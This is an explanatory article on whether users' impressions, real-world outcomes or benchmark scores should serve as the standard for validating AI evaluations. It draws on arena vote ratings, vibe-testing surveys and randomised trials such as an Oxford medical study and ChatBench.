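# Practitioner impressions as a validation criterion for AI evaluations

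## What it means to validate an AI evaluation

A practitioner impression is a judgement of an AI model's quality that someone forms by using the model, without a fixed scoring rule. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and developers use to compare models. The two often disagree, and people who work with a model every day may find it better or worse than its scores suggest. Some researchers treat such a disagreement as evidence against the benchmark, while others treat it as evidence that impressions are a poor guide. Validating a benchmark means gathering evidence that its scores mean what people take them to mean. Most of the vocabulary for this comes from psychology and educational testing, where researchers faced the same problem long before language models existed.

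### From a score to a claim

GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems, is a simple example. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) separates the parts of such a benchmark. The task is to give short answers to the problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer only if it equals the stored one. Task and metric together stand in for a phenomenon, "multi-step mathematical reasoning". A developer whose model solves 95% of the problems usually goes beyond reporting that score and claims that the model reasons well, and a buyer will take this claim to hold for problems outside the set.

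The step from the score to the claim needs to be checked. Unlike a ruler measuring a table, AI benchmarks measure abstract qualities only indirectly, as *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) points out. A model can score well because its training data included the questions, or because the tasks require a different ability from the one named in the benchmark's title.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, found a benchmark that is probably mislabeled. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared how the benchmarks ordered the models, using rank correlation (ρ), which runs from −1 (reversed orderings) through 0 (no relation) to +1 (identical orderings). BBQ-accuracy is supposed to measure social bias, but its ordering correlated more strongly with those from reasoning benchmarks than with those from other bias benchmarks. A developer who cites a good BBQ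 score as evidence of low bias may therefore mostly be reporting that the model reasons well. This matters because BBQ-accuracy is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model.

Comparing benchmarks with one another provides limited evidence of validity. Desai and colleagues note that researchers have validated few benchmarks, if any, so two that agree could both be wrong. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what its designers said it did, 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results. About a fifth did not define what they were measuring, and without a definition, as *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) observes, nobody can establish whether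 the benchmark succeeds.

### An entrance exam as the model case

The SAT, a US college entrance exam, is meant to measure readiness for college. Readiness is the test's construct, the quality it is designed to measure. Nobody can observe readiness directly, but the exam's owner can wait a year and see how the students did. In its *Results and Key Takeaways from the National SAT Validity Study*, College Board examined how well SAT scores predicted first-year grades and whether students returned for a second year, using data from more than 223,000 students at 171 colleges.

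First-year grades are the criterion here, the measure used to check another measure. Criterion validity is how well a test's scores agree with or predict the criterion. For AI models, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) frames the predictive version as whether the score predicts how the model performs after deployment.

A criterion also makes it possible to compare rival predictors. At a group of highly selective US colleges, four years of teachers' marks did not forecast college grades better than a few hours of testing, according to Overdeck's summary of a 2025 working paper by Friedman, Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine. Predicted first-year averages differed by less than 0.1 between students who arrived with a perfect 4.0 school average and those who arrived with 3.2. The comparison covers only admitted students, so it is weak evidence about applicants in general. College grades were the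 criterion here, and without them the argument over which predictor to trust would have rested on intuition.

Reliability, by contrast, is the extent to which repeated measurements, or different judges, give the same result. The exam is unreliable if a student gets very different scores on two versions taken in the same month, and an essay mark is unreliable if it depends on which teacher read the essay. A test must be reliable to be a good guide to anything, but a reliable test can still measure the wrong thing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) applies this to AI benchmarks, which can produce the same score every time while leaving out much of what they are supposed to cover.

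Construct validity is the broadest of these terms. It is how well the evidence as a whole supports reading a score as a measure of the intended quality. A strong correlation with grades helps the case for the SAT without settling it. Suppose that fast readers did well both in the exam and in first-year courses. The exam would then predict grades nicely, and a college that read a low score as "not ready" would still be misjudging slow readers. Evidence also attaches to a use. An exam that sorts applicants well may be useless for deciding which of them need extra mathematics teaching. (Psychometricians, the specialists in this kind of measurement, disagree about what validity is at bottom.)

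The criterion can be faulty too, and much of the dispute over impressions is about such faults. Students can raise their grades by choosing easy courses. Testers call this criterion contamination, because the criterion responds to something that is not part of the quality of interest. Grades also miss parts of readiness, such as the ability to work without supervision, and this is called criterion deficiency. A user's opinion of an AI model can have both faults. It is contaminated if the user likes an answer because it is flattering, and it is deficient if the user approves a piece of code without noticing a security hole.

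### Five things people call impressions

"What users think" can refer to at least five kinds of evidence, which differ in whose judgement counts, whether the judge knows which model they are judging, and how carefully they judge.

| Kind of impression | Does the judge know the model? | Whose judgement | Care taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private feeling after use | Yes | One person, on that person's own work | Varies, usually with no record |
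| Public report or complaint | Yes | People who chose to post | Varies; readers may never see the prompts |
| Blind pairwise vote | Not until after voting | A large crowd of volunteers | Often one quick reading, with no marking guide |
| Expert rating under a protocol | Depends on the protocol | A few selected specialists | High, with written criteria and sometimes a second rater |
| Self-report of benefit | Yes | Users, or participants in a trial | Usually an estimate from memory |

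Most people mean the private feeling. Some form it through vibe-testing, which means trying a model on their own prompts and judging the answers by their own criteria. Others notice after a few weeks that they have stopped, or started, double-checking the model's work.

Public reports of these impressions add a further difficulty because only some people post. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) write in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that complaints that a model "got dumber" have followed almost every widely used model. They treat a complaint as a comparison between what a person received and what that person expected. The complaint alone doesn't show which of the two changed. The company may have changed the model behind the product name, and the users and their questions change as well.

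Blind votes come from arenas, websites where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote. The largest is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side, and chooses one of four buttons: the left answer is better, the right answer is better, tie, or both are bad. The models' names appear only after the vote. Visitors can also compare models whose names they can see, but Arena's *FAQ* states that those votes do not count towards the rankings, so reputation has little chance to sway the result. Anyone can take part, and nobody tells voters what to look for. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for a comparison instead of a score because they could not expect so many different people to apply one marking scheme consistently. In their early data, about 90,000 users had cast some 240,000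 votes, an average of fewer than three each. The average conversation lasted 1.3 turns, so most votes rested on one question and one pair of answers.

An expert rating under a protocol is a borderline case of the definition, since the protocol supplies part of a scoring rule. Bean and colleagues used this method in their review to judge benchmark papers rather than models. They gave 29 specialists a codebook of questions and had a random sample of 46 papers reviewed twice. Agreement between reviewers averaged 0.524, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is moderate agreement from trained people with written instructions, which is worth remembering when someone proposes expert opinion as the gold standard.

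A self-report of benefit is more about the user than the model. A user who says "It saves me an hour a day" is making a causal claim, comparing their day with the same day without the AI, which never happened. The standard way to supply the missing comparison is a randomised controlled trial, in which people are randomly assigned to work with or without the AI. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns researchers against mistaking a proxy, such as lines of code or time on task, for the benefit they care about, so even a measured gain needs some interpretation.

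These kinds of evidence can contradict one another. In *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* (2024), Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang asked why Anthropic's Claude ranked so low on the votes "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". They then adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, a method known as style control. Votes and anecdotes both reflect users' impressions, so anyone who wants impressions to be the criterion has to specify which kind.

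### How an arena turns votes into ratings

A single vote carries very little information, and most pairs of models on a large arena meet rarely or never. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons, gets a full ranking out of such patchy data by assigning each model one number, its strength. The chance that one model beats another depends only on the gap between their two numbers. On the scale that arenas use, borrowed from the Elo ratings of chess players, the relation is:

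chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

Suppose model A has a rating of 1400 and model B a rating of 1300. B's rating minus A's is −100, and dividing by 400 gives −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1 divided by 1.56 is about 0.64. So a model rated 100 points higher than another wins about 64% of votes between them, leaving ties aside. A gap of 200 points gives about 76%, and 400 points about 91%.

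In practice, the votes are known and the ratings are not, so a computer searches for the ratings that would have made the recorded votes most probable. If A and B were the only two models and A had won 64 of 100 votes, it would find a gap of 100 points. With hundreds of models, it fits all the results at once, so it can use shared opponents to compare two models that were never paired. Chiang and colleagues' platform deliberately shows some pairs more often than others, chiefly closely matched ones, so they correct for this by giving more weight to votes on rarely shown pairs. When LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced the site, with nine models and 4,700 votes, it used the standard Elo method, which adjusts two ratings after every contest. The team later switched to fitting all votes together because that gives better statistical estimates. As a final step, Arena multiplies the fitted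 numbers by 400 and adds 1000, which it calls "purely cosmetic".

Small gaps in score mean almost nothing. On a 2026 Arena list of text models, one version of Claude Fable 5 scored 1506 and one version of Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1505. By the formula, voters would prefer Claude Fable 5 in 50.1% of votes. Larger gaps can also mean less than they seem to. A small open model derived from Google's Gemma 2 scored 1280 on the same list, which implies it would still win about one vote in five against Claude Fable 5, presumably because many everyday prompts are easy enough for both.

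Ratings have two limits as a validation criterion. First, a 64% win rate is an average over voters and prompts, so the rating is the same whether every voter slightly prefers model A or 64% of voters always prefer it and the rest never do. Second, ratings are purely relative. Adding 50 points to every model's rating would leave all the predictions unchanged, so a rating cannot show whether a model is good enough for a given job. The "both are bad" button provides some information about this, and how often voters press it can change independently of the ranking. Chen and colleagues found that voters pressed it increasingly often for the same pairs of unchanged models, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend.

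### Three positions

Some people judge a benchmark by whether it matches users' impressions. They argue that chat models exist to serve people, so a benchmark has failed if it ranks models differently from how their users rank them. Chiang and colleagues, who presented their arena in 2024, called human satisfaction "the ultimate end-to-end metric". Others use real outcomes as the standard, such as bugs fixed or measured hours saved, regardless of how users felt about the model. A third group holds that no single measure can be the standard, because votes and outcomes are also flawed measurements, and that a benchmark needs several kinds of evidence suited to how its score will be used. None of these groups thinks high or repeatable scores are enough to validate a benchmark.

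## The case for user impressions as the standard

People use an AI model to get something done, and they are usually the first to know whether it worked. A programmer sees whether the model's patch fits the project, and a lawyer sees whether a summary kept the clause that matters. On this view, a benchmark is a substitute for that knowledge that is easier to obtain, and when the two disagree, users' judgment should take precedence. Users also try models on tasks that no developer could have trained on, because they come from private files or from a problem that came up that morning. Companies have confirmed some user complaints about faults that their own tests had missed.

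### Why experienced users distrust summary scores

The programmer Dan Luu gives a careful version of this view in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*. He asked people whose judgement he trusts, all outside the AI companies, how they decide whether a model is good. They were mostly "just going on vibes and collecting impressions from other people", because benchmark results didn't give them a better idea of a model's quality.

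In *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Luu uses the example of DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks on which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 67% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 54%. He writes that so large a gap did not match his experience or that of anyone whose judgement he trusts. When he looked at the tasks, he found that the models tied on 34 of them. Of the other 79, four were in Rust, and the rest were in languages for which he doesn't use AI agents or uses them only on trivial problems. Only one of the four Rust tasks vaguely resembled something he had done in the past year, so he called the score meaningless for him personally. He also points out that on most tasks, the best models either pass every attempt or fail nearly every attempt. The ranking therefore depends on the small remainder, and swapping a few tasks could reverse it.

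Senior SWE-Bench, a rival benchmark, ranked Opus 4.8 ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. This result looked just as implausible to Luu, and here he found faults in the scoring. The benchmark uses a language model to judge whether a solution is "tasteful". When Luu reran the same grader on the same solutions, its verdict differed from the official one 23% of the time. One solution appeared to do exactly what the reference solution did, but it failed for length because the model that wrote it had spread the code over several lines. Luu's impression was useful because it led him to real defects, but people who audit only the rankings that surprise them will miss the same defects in rankings they agree with.

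Some users turn their private tasks into a small test. In *Why you should maintain a personal LLM coding benchmark*, ezyang (2025) recommends that users collect problems they have actually given a model, which takes little effort on top of ordinary work. Once such a test becomes public, AI companies can train models for it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) asks models to draw a pelican riding a bicycle, and his "deeply unscientific benchmark" is now so well known that people often ask whether AI companies train for it. Willison has spot-checked this by trying other animals on other vehicles. He has also built a tool for running evaluations, his third attempt at one, so he is not satisfied with impressions alone.

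Luu is also wary of quick impressions. In one of his tests, he asked models to speed up a piece of code. Repeated runs of GPT-5.5 at a single setting had a standard deviation of 0.075, on a scale where 1.0 means no change in speed. The averages for the best and worst GPT settings he tried differed by only 0.069, so someone who ran each setting once could easily have seen the worst one beat the best. Luu likens choosing a model after one good result to a gambler's faith in lucky socks. The impressions he trusts come from people who have used the models a lot, and long use averages over many runs.

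Even long use doesn't resolve every conflict between impressions and benchmarks. While debugging, Luu found that Opus 4.8 made up bad explanations much more often than GPT-5.5 did, and the handful of people he asked had noticed the same thing, including some who prefer Claude. Yet Opus scored far higher on two benchmarks of how well models detect or avoid false information. A strict defender of impressions would have to call those benchmarks invalid. Luu suspects that they measure something different from what happens in debugging, but he allows that he and the others may have been unlucky or used Opus badly, and says he would need to run experiments to be confident.

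### What people look for when they vibe-test

For *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked 51 volunteers recruited through social media how they judge models. Nearly all had technical backgrounds, and 92% used AI tools daily. Of those who answered, 82% said they had vibe-tested models, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They most often named workflow and style fit as what benchmarks miss. When asked how they judge an answer themselves, however, they most often chose correctness (92%), which benchmarks do try to measure, while 59% chose clarity and 41% workflow fit.

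These percentages probably overstate how common the practice is, because the welcome page introduced the survey as a study of vibe-testing, which likely attracted people who do it. The 86% is the share of respondents who had *ever* encountered such a model, so it doesn't show how often this happens or whether the person or the benchmark was right.

Itzhak and colleagues also collected 40 public comparisons of models from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites. They found that people adapt both the prompt and the standard for judging the answer to themselves. One reviewer asked for a technical idea explained through cooking, for readers without a technical background, and then praised the answer that felt more familiar. Another person could prefer the more detailed of the same two answers without either person being wrong.

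### A simulated vibe test

To find out whether this changes which model wins, Itzhak and colleagues automated the process. They wrote four personas, short descriptions of imagined users ranging from a beginning student to an advanced developer. A language model then rewrote 100 problems from MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks, as each persona might ask them. One original problem is to write a function that checks whether two numbers differ in exactly one bit. In the beginner's version, a statistics student asks for readable code rather than fast code, with a short explanation before each block. The researchers also made neutral paraphrases, which changed the wording without adding anything about the user.

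LLM judges, language models that grade other models' answers, compared the answers from each persona's point of view. If only one answer passed the benchmark's tests, it won. Otherwise, the judges chose based on qualities such as clarity and workflow fit, weighted by the persona's priorities. The table shows the share of comparisons that GPT-5.1, OpenAI's leading model in late 2025, won against GPT-OSS-20B, a much smaller OpenAI model.

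| Persona | Original prompts | Neutral paraphrases | Personalised prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.77 |
| Intermediate learner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| AI researcher | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.43 |
| Advanced developer | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.58 |

The models' different default styles probably explain the change. GPT-5.1 tended to give short answers focused on the solution, while GPT-OSS-20B wrote long, tutorial-style ones. Judges acting for a beginner preferred GPT-OSS-20B's answers until the prompt asked for teaching, and then GPT-5.1 taught as well. Bare benchmark prompts show a model's default style, which may differ from how it answers a user who explains what they need. The extra length of the personalised prompts does not explain the whole change, since adding one to three words, such as "simple", raised GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner from 0.03 to 0.16.

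Both models solved about 94% of the original problems, so the judges were nearly always choosing between two correct answers. When Itzhak and colleagues counted every problem that both models solved as a tie, GPT-5.1's win rate for the beginner rose by only 8 points, from 0.02 to 0.10, instead of 74. They conclude that jointly correct answers do not drive most of the shift, but the much smaller rise suggests otherwise. This helps the case for impressions in one respect, because the judges still had strong preferences where a pass/fail benchmark could not separate the models. It also means that the experiment provides no evidence that impressions catch errors that benchmarks miss.

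No actual beginners took part, and the human evidence is thin. Six graduate students judged 32 of the comparisons, again from a persona's point of view. Two students who saw the same pair of answers chose the same winner 94% of the time on the original prompts but only 40% of the time on the personalised ones, where agreement corrected for chance was −0.17, slightly worse than guessing. Only a few of the comparisons used personalised prompts, and some students admitted to skimming the longest answers. Itzhak and colleagues therefore treat this result as inconclusive, which leaves the most striking column of the table without human support.

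The choice of judges also affected the results. GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-20B both helped judge their own answers. Without their votes, GPT-5.1's win rate on personalised prompts fell slightly for the beginner, from 0.77 to 0.72. For the advanced developer it fell from 0.58 to 0.40, which reversed the result. The experiment makes it plausible that a user's framing can change which model suits them, but how often this happens with real users is still unknown.

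### Impressions inside product teams

People who build products on language models have to act on their evaluations. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 of them between February and May 2025, in fields that included healthcare, law and education. Twelve began with informal "vibe checks", which one called "irreplaceable". Several used public leaderboards to narrow their choice of model, but none ran a comprehensive benchmark suite on their own product. One described such benchmarks as "bordering on useless" for that purpose.

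Fifteen of the 19 worked with domain experts. The researchers describe these experts as "living benchmarks", people whom a team consults again and again to see whether the system is getting better or worse. Lawyers checked the accuracy of a legal product. A team that built retail applications interviewed interior designers, showed them the product, and then had them score its outputs on a platform made for the purpose. Detailed knowledge can matter a great deal in such work. A participant who worked on clinical reports said that one wrong word could negate the whole report, and an ordinary user might never notice that word. (Whether experts have better judgement than crowds in general is a separate question.)

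Teams often made their impressions more systematic. The designer of a creative-writing assistant ran the same kind of prompt for different characters, asked whether each result sounded like a real person, and recorded marks in a large spreadsheet. Another participant noted what he liked and disliked in the outputs and turned those notes into a list of written criteria. In both cases the impression came first and supplied the standard for later checks. Van der Maden and colleagues argue that manual checking may be a necessary response to systems whose outputs vary from run to run and often have no single right answer. Earlier researchers had treated it as a stopgap until better metrics arrived.

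The interviews are better evidence that impressions are popular than that they are valid. Participants described their own practice, and nobody compared their vibe checks with how the products later performed. Some relied on impressions because they had nothing better. One said that his team had struggled to find a good method and "ended up with just some sort of vibe, feeling". The participants were also judging whole products, whose quality depends on the prompt, the search system and the interface as well as the model.

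Impressions were often hard to act on, too. A tester told one team that its chatbot seemed patronising. The team accepted this but did not know whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its answers. Seventeen of the 19 participants had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements, though numerical scores were also hard to act on. One participant asked her colleagues what they would do if their product scored 0.5 for faithfulness to its source documents, and the best answer she got was that they would watch for trends.

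### Whose impressions?

If impressions are the standard, someone has to decide what happens when people disagree. In one team's user tests, engineers called an odd response a bug, but the user was delighted with it. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) tried to measure such disagreement with votes from Chatbot Arena. They used a 2023 dataset with 20 models and kept the 115 voters, out of 13,383, who had cast at least 25 votes. They ranked the models separately for each of these voters and compared each ranking with the one from everyone's votes.

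The result depended heavily on the rating method. The average rank correlation between personal rankings and the overall ranking was 0.04, or almost none, with Bradley–Terry ratings and 0.43 with Elo ratings. Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. But both correlations come from the same people and votes, so differences in taste cannot explain the gap between them.

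Sparse data can probably explain why a voter's personal ranking differs from the crowd's. The average voter in the study wrote about 59 prompts. Each vote involves two models, so each of the 20 models appeared about six times per voter. Suppose a voter prefers one model to its opponents 64% of the time. By chance alone, that model would still win three or fewer of its six contests about 37% of the time. A personal ranking built from so few votes will contain many errors, even if the voter's taste exactly matches the crowd's.

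Having few votes is a particular problem for Bradley–Terry ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that the method works well only if several assumptions hold. In its plain form, it sets no upper limit on the rating of a model that has never lost, so a model that won both its contests can outrank one that won nine of ten. In this study, Elo could move a rating by at most 32 points per vote, so two wins could not raise a model very far.

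Gârbacea and colleagues interpret the gap the opposite way, suggesting that Elo hides real disagreement by smoothing each person's ranking towards the aggregate. However, every model starts with the same Elo rating, and each personal ranking uses only that person's votes, so smoothing would pull the models towards equal ratings rather than towards the aggregate ranking. The 0.43 figure looks like the better guide, and it is probably too low, because random errors in a ranking weaken its correlation with any other ranking.

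Even much larger samples can leave a ranking unclear. In *SlopBench*, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) asked website visitors which of two texts was "sloppier", meaning more like stiff, repetitive AI writing. The resulting ranking of 18 models was too noisy to interpret, even though each model took part in at least 142 contests, more than 20 times as many as in a typical personal ranking by Gârbacea and colleagues.

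Some of the disagreement between voters is probably real. Gârbacea and colleagues trained a program on 97 of their voters to predict a person's ratings from the topics and writing style of that person's prompts. When they tested it on the other 18, its errors were 35% smaller for Elo ratings and 12% smaller for Bradley–Terry ratings than the errors from predicting the average ranking for everyone. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers also used those 18 voters to choose the program's design. The gains also reflect differences in what voters need as well as differences in taste. A model that is good at code and poor at history will win more votes from a programmer than from a history student, even if the two would agree about every answer.

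To separate noise from lasting differences between people, researchers could split each frequent voter's votes into two random halves and rank the models from each half. If a voter's two rankings agreed with each other much better than with rankings from equally small samples of other people's votes, the voter would differ from the crowd. If they agreed no better, noise would be enough to explain the low correlations.

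For now, defenders of impressions face a trade-off. Their best argument is that users test models on their own private work, which supports using each person's own ranking. But hardly anyone casts enough votes to make such a ranking reliable. Pooling everyone's votes solves that problem, but it brings in tasks that a given user never does.

Rankings for groups of similar users are a reasonable compromise. Gârbacea and colleagues propose one for people who ask formal technical questions and another for people who explore creative topics casually. A benchmark could then be valid for one group and not for another. Someone would still have to choose the groups and decide what counts as good for each. Agreeing on what counts as good can be difficult even within one company. A participant in van der Maden and colleagues' study found that designers, product managers and engineers meant different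 things by a good answer. They settled on judging whether answers stuck to the customer's documents, because that was the standard "they were rejecting the least".

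## The case for real outcomes as the standard

Colleagues who cannot agree on what a good answer looks like may still agree on whether a customer's problem was solved. People use models to reach a correct decision, finish a job sooner, ship code with fewer defects or get treated for an illness. By the standard of real outcomes, a model is good to the extent that these things happen more often with it than without it. Benchmark scores and users' impressions only predict this, since users have seen the answers but often not the results. For example, a programmer who likes a patch doesn't yet know whether it will break something next month.

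Ehud Reiter (2026), in *NLG Evaluation*, argues for measuring real-world impact in natural language generation, the study of software that writes text. By real-world impact he means a change in key performance indicators, the figures an organisation uses to judge its work, when people actually use a system. Researchers can measure it with randomised trials, by showing different versions to different users, or by comparing results before and after people start using a system. Reiter finds very little such work in his field. He expects most evaluations to keep using simpler and cheaper methods, but would like a significant minority to measure impact.

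Reiter argues in *Benchmarks distract us from what matters* that benchmarks draw attention to whatever is easy to score. In his own work on AI for patients, models have repeatedly written texts that upset people, so he welcomed the greater emotional sensitivity of OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which the standard benchmarks didn't measure. Reiter firmly advocates measuring outcomes, but nobody had done so here, so he relied partly on the impressions of people who told him the model did better in some patient-facing applications.

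### The Oxford medical trial

Reiter's main example of an impact study is a randomised trial led by the University of Oxford, which *Nature Medicine* published in February 2026. Doctors helped write ten medical scenarios, ranging from a common cold to a brain haemorrhage. The researchers recruited 1,298 people in Britain, who had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, such as seeing a GP or calling an ambulance. Three randomly assigned groups each used one model: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A fourth group used any other sources they liked, and most people chose a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The results below come from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* and Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026).

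| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using other sources | 47% | About 43% |

People with a chatbot were significantly worse at identifying the condition than people without one, and no better at deciding what to do.

In the conversation logs, the models named at least one correct condition in 65% to 73% of cases, compared with 94.9% when they were given the whole scenario. Participants had often left out details. The participants' own conclusions included a correct condition less often still, by at least another 30 percentage points. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) offers a partial explanation, that the models' answers often mixed good and bad suggestions, which people struggled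 to tell apart.

Small differences in wording could greatly change the model's advice. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two participants who were given the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, and reported similar symptoms to GPT-4o. One said they had suddenly developed "the worst headache ever", and the model correctly advised getting help immediately. The other reported a "terrible headache", and the model suggested it was a migraine and recommended resting in a dark room.

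Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that it is somewhat misleading to say the models performed "alone", because people with expertise had probably written those queries. Her objection is fair, and it also helps to explain the result. Members of the public have to decide unaided which symptoms to mention, whereas in a benchmark question someone who knows medicine has already chosen them. Reiter notes that the models also did well when another language model played the patient, so a simulated user was not an adequate substitute for a real one.

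A doctor would ask questions to fill in what a patient left out. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026), two experts rated 12 of the trial's 1,800 conversations with an instrument designed for selecting medical students. The raters didn't know which model they were reading or whether the participant had chosen correctly. They rarely saw a model ask targeted questions at the right time, and they judged this ability to structure a conversation as the models' weakest point. The sample is small and unusual because it includes only the longest conversations from two scenarios.

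The drop from 94.9% to 34.5% doesn't by itself prove that benchmarks fail to predict real use, though the trial is often cited as proof. SAT scores are on a different scale from college grades, but they are still useful if students with higher scores tend to get higher grades. Similarly, a medical benchmark could overstate every model by 60 points and still identify the one that helps people most. Three models are too few to test whether benchmarks can do this. The comparison with MedQA, a benchmark of medical exam questions, is stronger evidence against benchmarks. Models did better on MedQA than with real people in 26 of 30 comparisons, and some scores above 80% went with user results below 20%, which suggests that a high score on a topic is a poor guide to how users will do with it. The most serious problem is that people did worse with the chatbots than without them. A model's score alone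 cannot show this, because it includes no comparison with a person who has only a search engine.

The participants were acting out illnesses they didn't have. A person in real pain might describe it better, or might be too frightened to describe it well. Reiter says such a study should ideally use real patients. The acting affects the comparison between people and models more than the comparison between the groups of people, who all worked from the same kind of script.

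### ChatBench

Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) studied the same issue in *ChatBench* using ordinary benchmark items, 396 mathematics, physics and moral reasoning questions from the widely used multiple-choice exam benchmark MMLU. In their main study, 650 online workers answered some questions alone and others with the help of an unnamed chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. The workers had to send the chatbot at least one serious message but could otherwise use it as they liked. Each model also answered every question on its own, 50 times in each of several test formats.

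Chang and colleagues found that when models answered with a single letter, a standard format, their accuracy differed from that of people using them by an average of 21 percentage points. When the models answered in free text, the difference fell to 10 points. About half of the difference therefore came from the answer format, which a benchmark designer could fix without recruiting any users.

Across individual questions, a model's accuracy on its own had a correlation of only about 0.45 with the accuracy of people using it. Chang and colleagues calculate that the correlation would have been between 0.88 and 0.94 if people using a model had performed like the model alone. The benchmark also exaggerated the difference between the models. GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by 25 points when the models worked alone, but by only 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 points among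 people who first tried the question themselves. A buyer who relied on the benchmark would have chosen the better model but greatly overestimated its advantage for users.

Chang and colleagues found that only 34% of the conversations resembled a benchmark test, with the user copying the question almost exactly, the model answering it and the user submitting that answer. They also examined conversations in which a person using GPT-4o got a question wrong that GPT-4o always got right alone. In 64% of these, the model either gave a wrong answer or never gave a clear one. Often the user had asked a related question that left out something essential. In the Oxford trial, by contrast, much of the loss in accuracy came after the model had named the right condition.

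ChatBench also reports results more favourable to AI help. When people answered a question first alone and then with a chatbot, the chatbot led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and to change only 10% of their right answers to wrong ones. People using Llama-3.1-8b, the weaker model, were more accurate than the model alone on 44% of questions and less accurate on 39%. A benchmark score can therefore overestimate or underestimate what people achieve with a model, depending on the model and the task.

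### Whether impressions would have predicted better

Both experiments count against benchmarks as predictors, but they don't show that users' impressions would have done better, because neither set of published results compares the two. Reports of the Oxford trial describe what participants decided and give no ratings of the chatbots. The ChatBench participants rated their confidence before answering each question, and afterwards wrote whether they had found the chatbot helpful and had noticed mistakes. But Chang and colleagues' main results don't compare these opinions with accuracy.

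There is some reason to doubt that ratings would have exposed the problem in the Oxford trial. A person who reads that a terrible headache is probably a migraine has no obvious way to know that the advice is dangerous. But this is a guess about what participants would have said. To test it, researchers would have to collect each person's rating of the model before revealing the right answer, and then see whether the highest-rated model was also the one that led to the best decisions. (Researchers have made a similar comparison between felt and measured speed in programming, which a later section covers.)

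More recent health studies have collected ratings without measuring people's decisions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) built a Google chatbot that asks for context before it answers, which the Oxford models rarely did. In a randomised, blinded study, participants rated it more helpful and relevant than an ordinary chatbot. Google's health app later offered 5,960 US adults a randomised study of chatbots that help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. According to *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), people who used the specialised versions were more likely to feel prepared and to want to use them again, and clinicians rated those conversations as more comprehensive. The chatbots may well have improved the appointments, but people can feel prepared without having a better appointment.

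*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, describes a trial in Kenya that measured both professional judgements of care and patients' health. The researchers randomly assigned clinical officers at 16 clinics to work with or without a language model that checked their notes during visits. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Reviewers who didn't know which group they were judging found more complete notes and better treatment plans in the AI group, according to the medical reference service epocrates. But treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in that group and 2.0% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant.

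The numbers are too small to support the claim, which a defender of outcomes could make, that the reviewers had approved of an improvement that did not help patients. If the groups were about equal in size, a result like this one is compatible with anything from roughly a fifth fewer failures to two-fifths more, and accounting for each clinician having seen many patients would widen the range. Two weeks is also a short time. In WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer credits the tool with prompting her to refer an infant with a heart defect. "That child would have just gone home", she says. A missed defect of that kind might cause no visible harm for months, so a 14-day measure could easily miss the benefit of catching it.

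### Objections and replies

The Kenyan result shows how expensive outcomes can be to measure. Serious failures are rare, so a trial needs a great many people to detect a change in their rate. Reiter considers a medical system that gives harmful output in 0.1% of cases unacceptable, but at that rate the Oxford trial's 1,800 conversations would contain only about two harmful ones. Intermediate outcomes, such as whether a person chose the right course of action, are much cheaper to measure. ChatBench paid its participants $5 each plus ten cents per correct answer, so 650 people cost roughly $4,000 before recruitment fees. But answering exam questions for small bonuses is quite different from making the decisions people care about.

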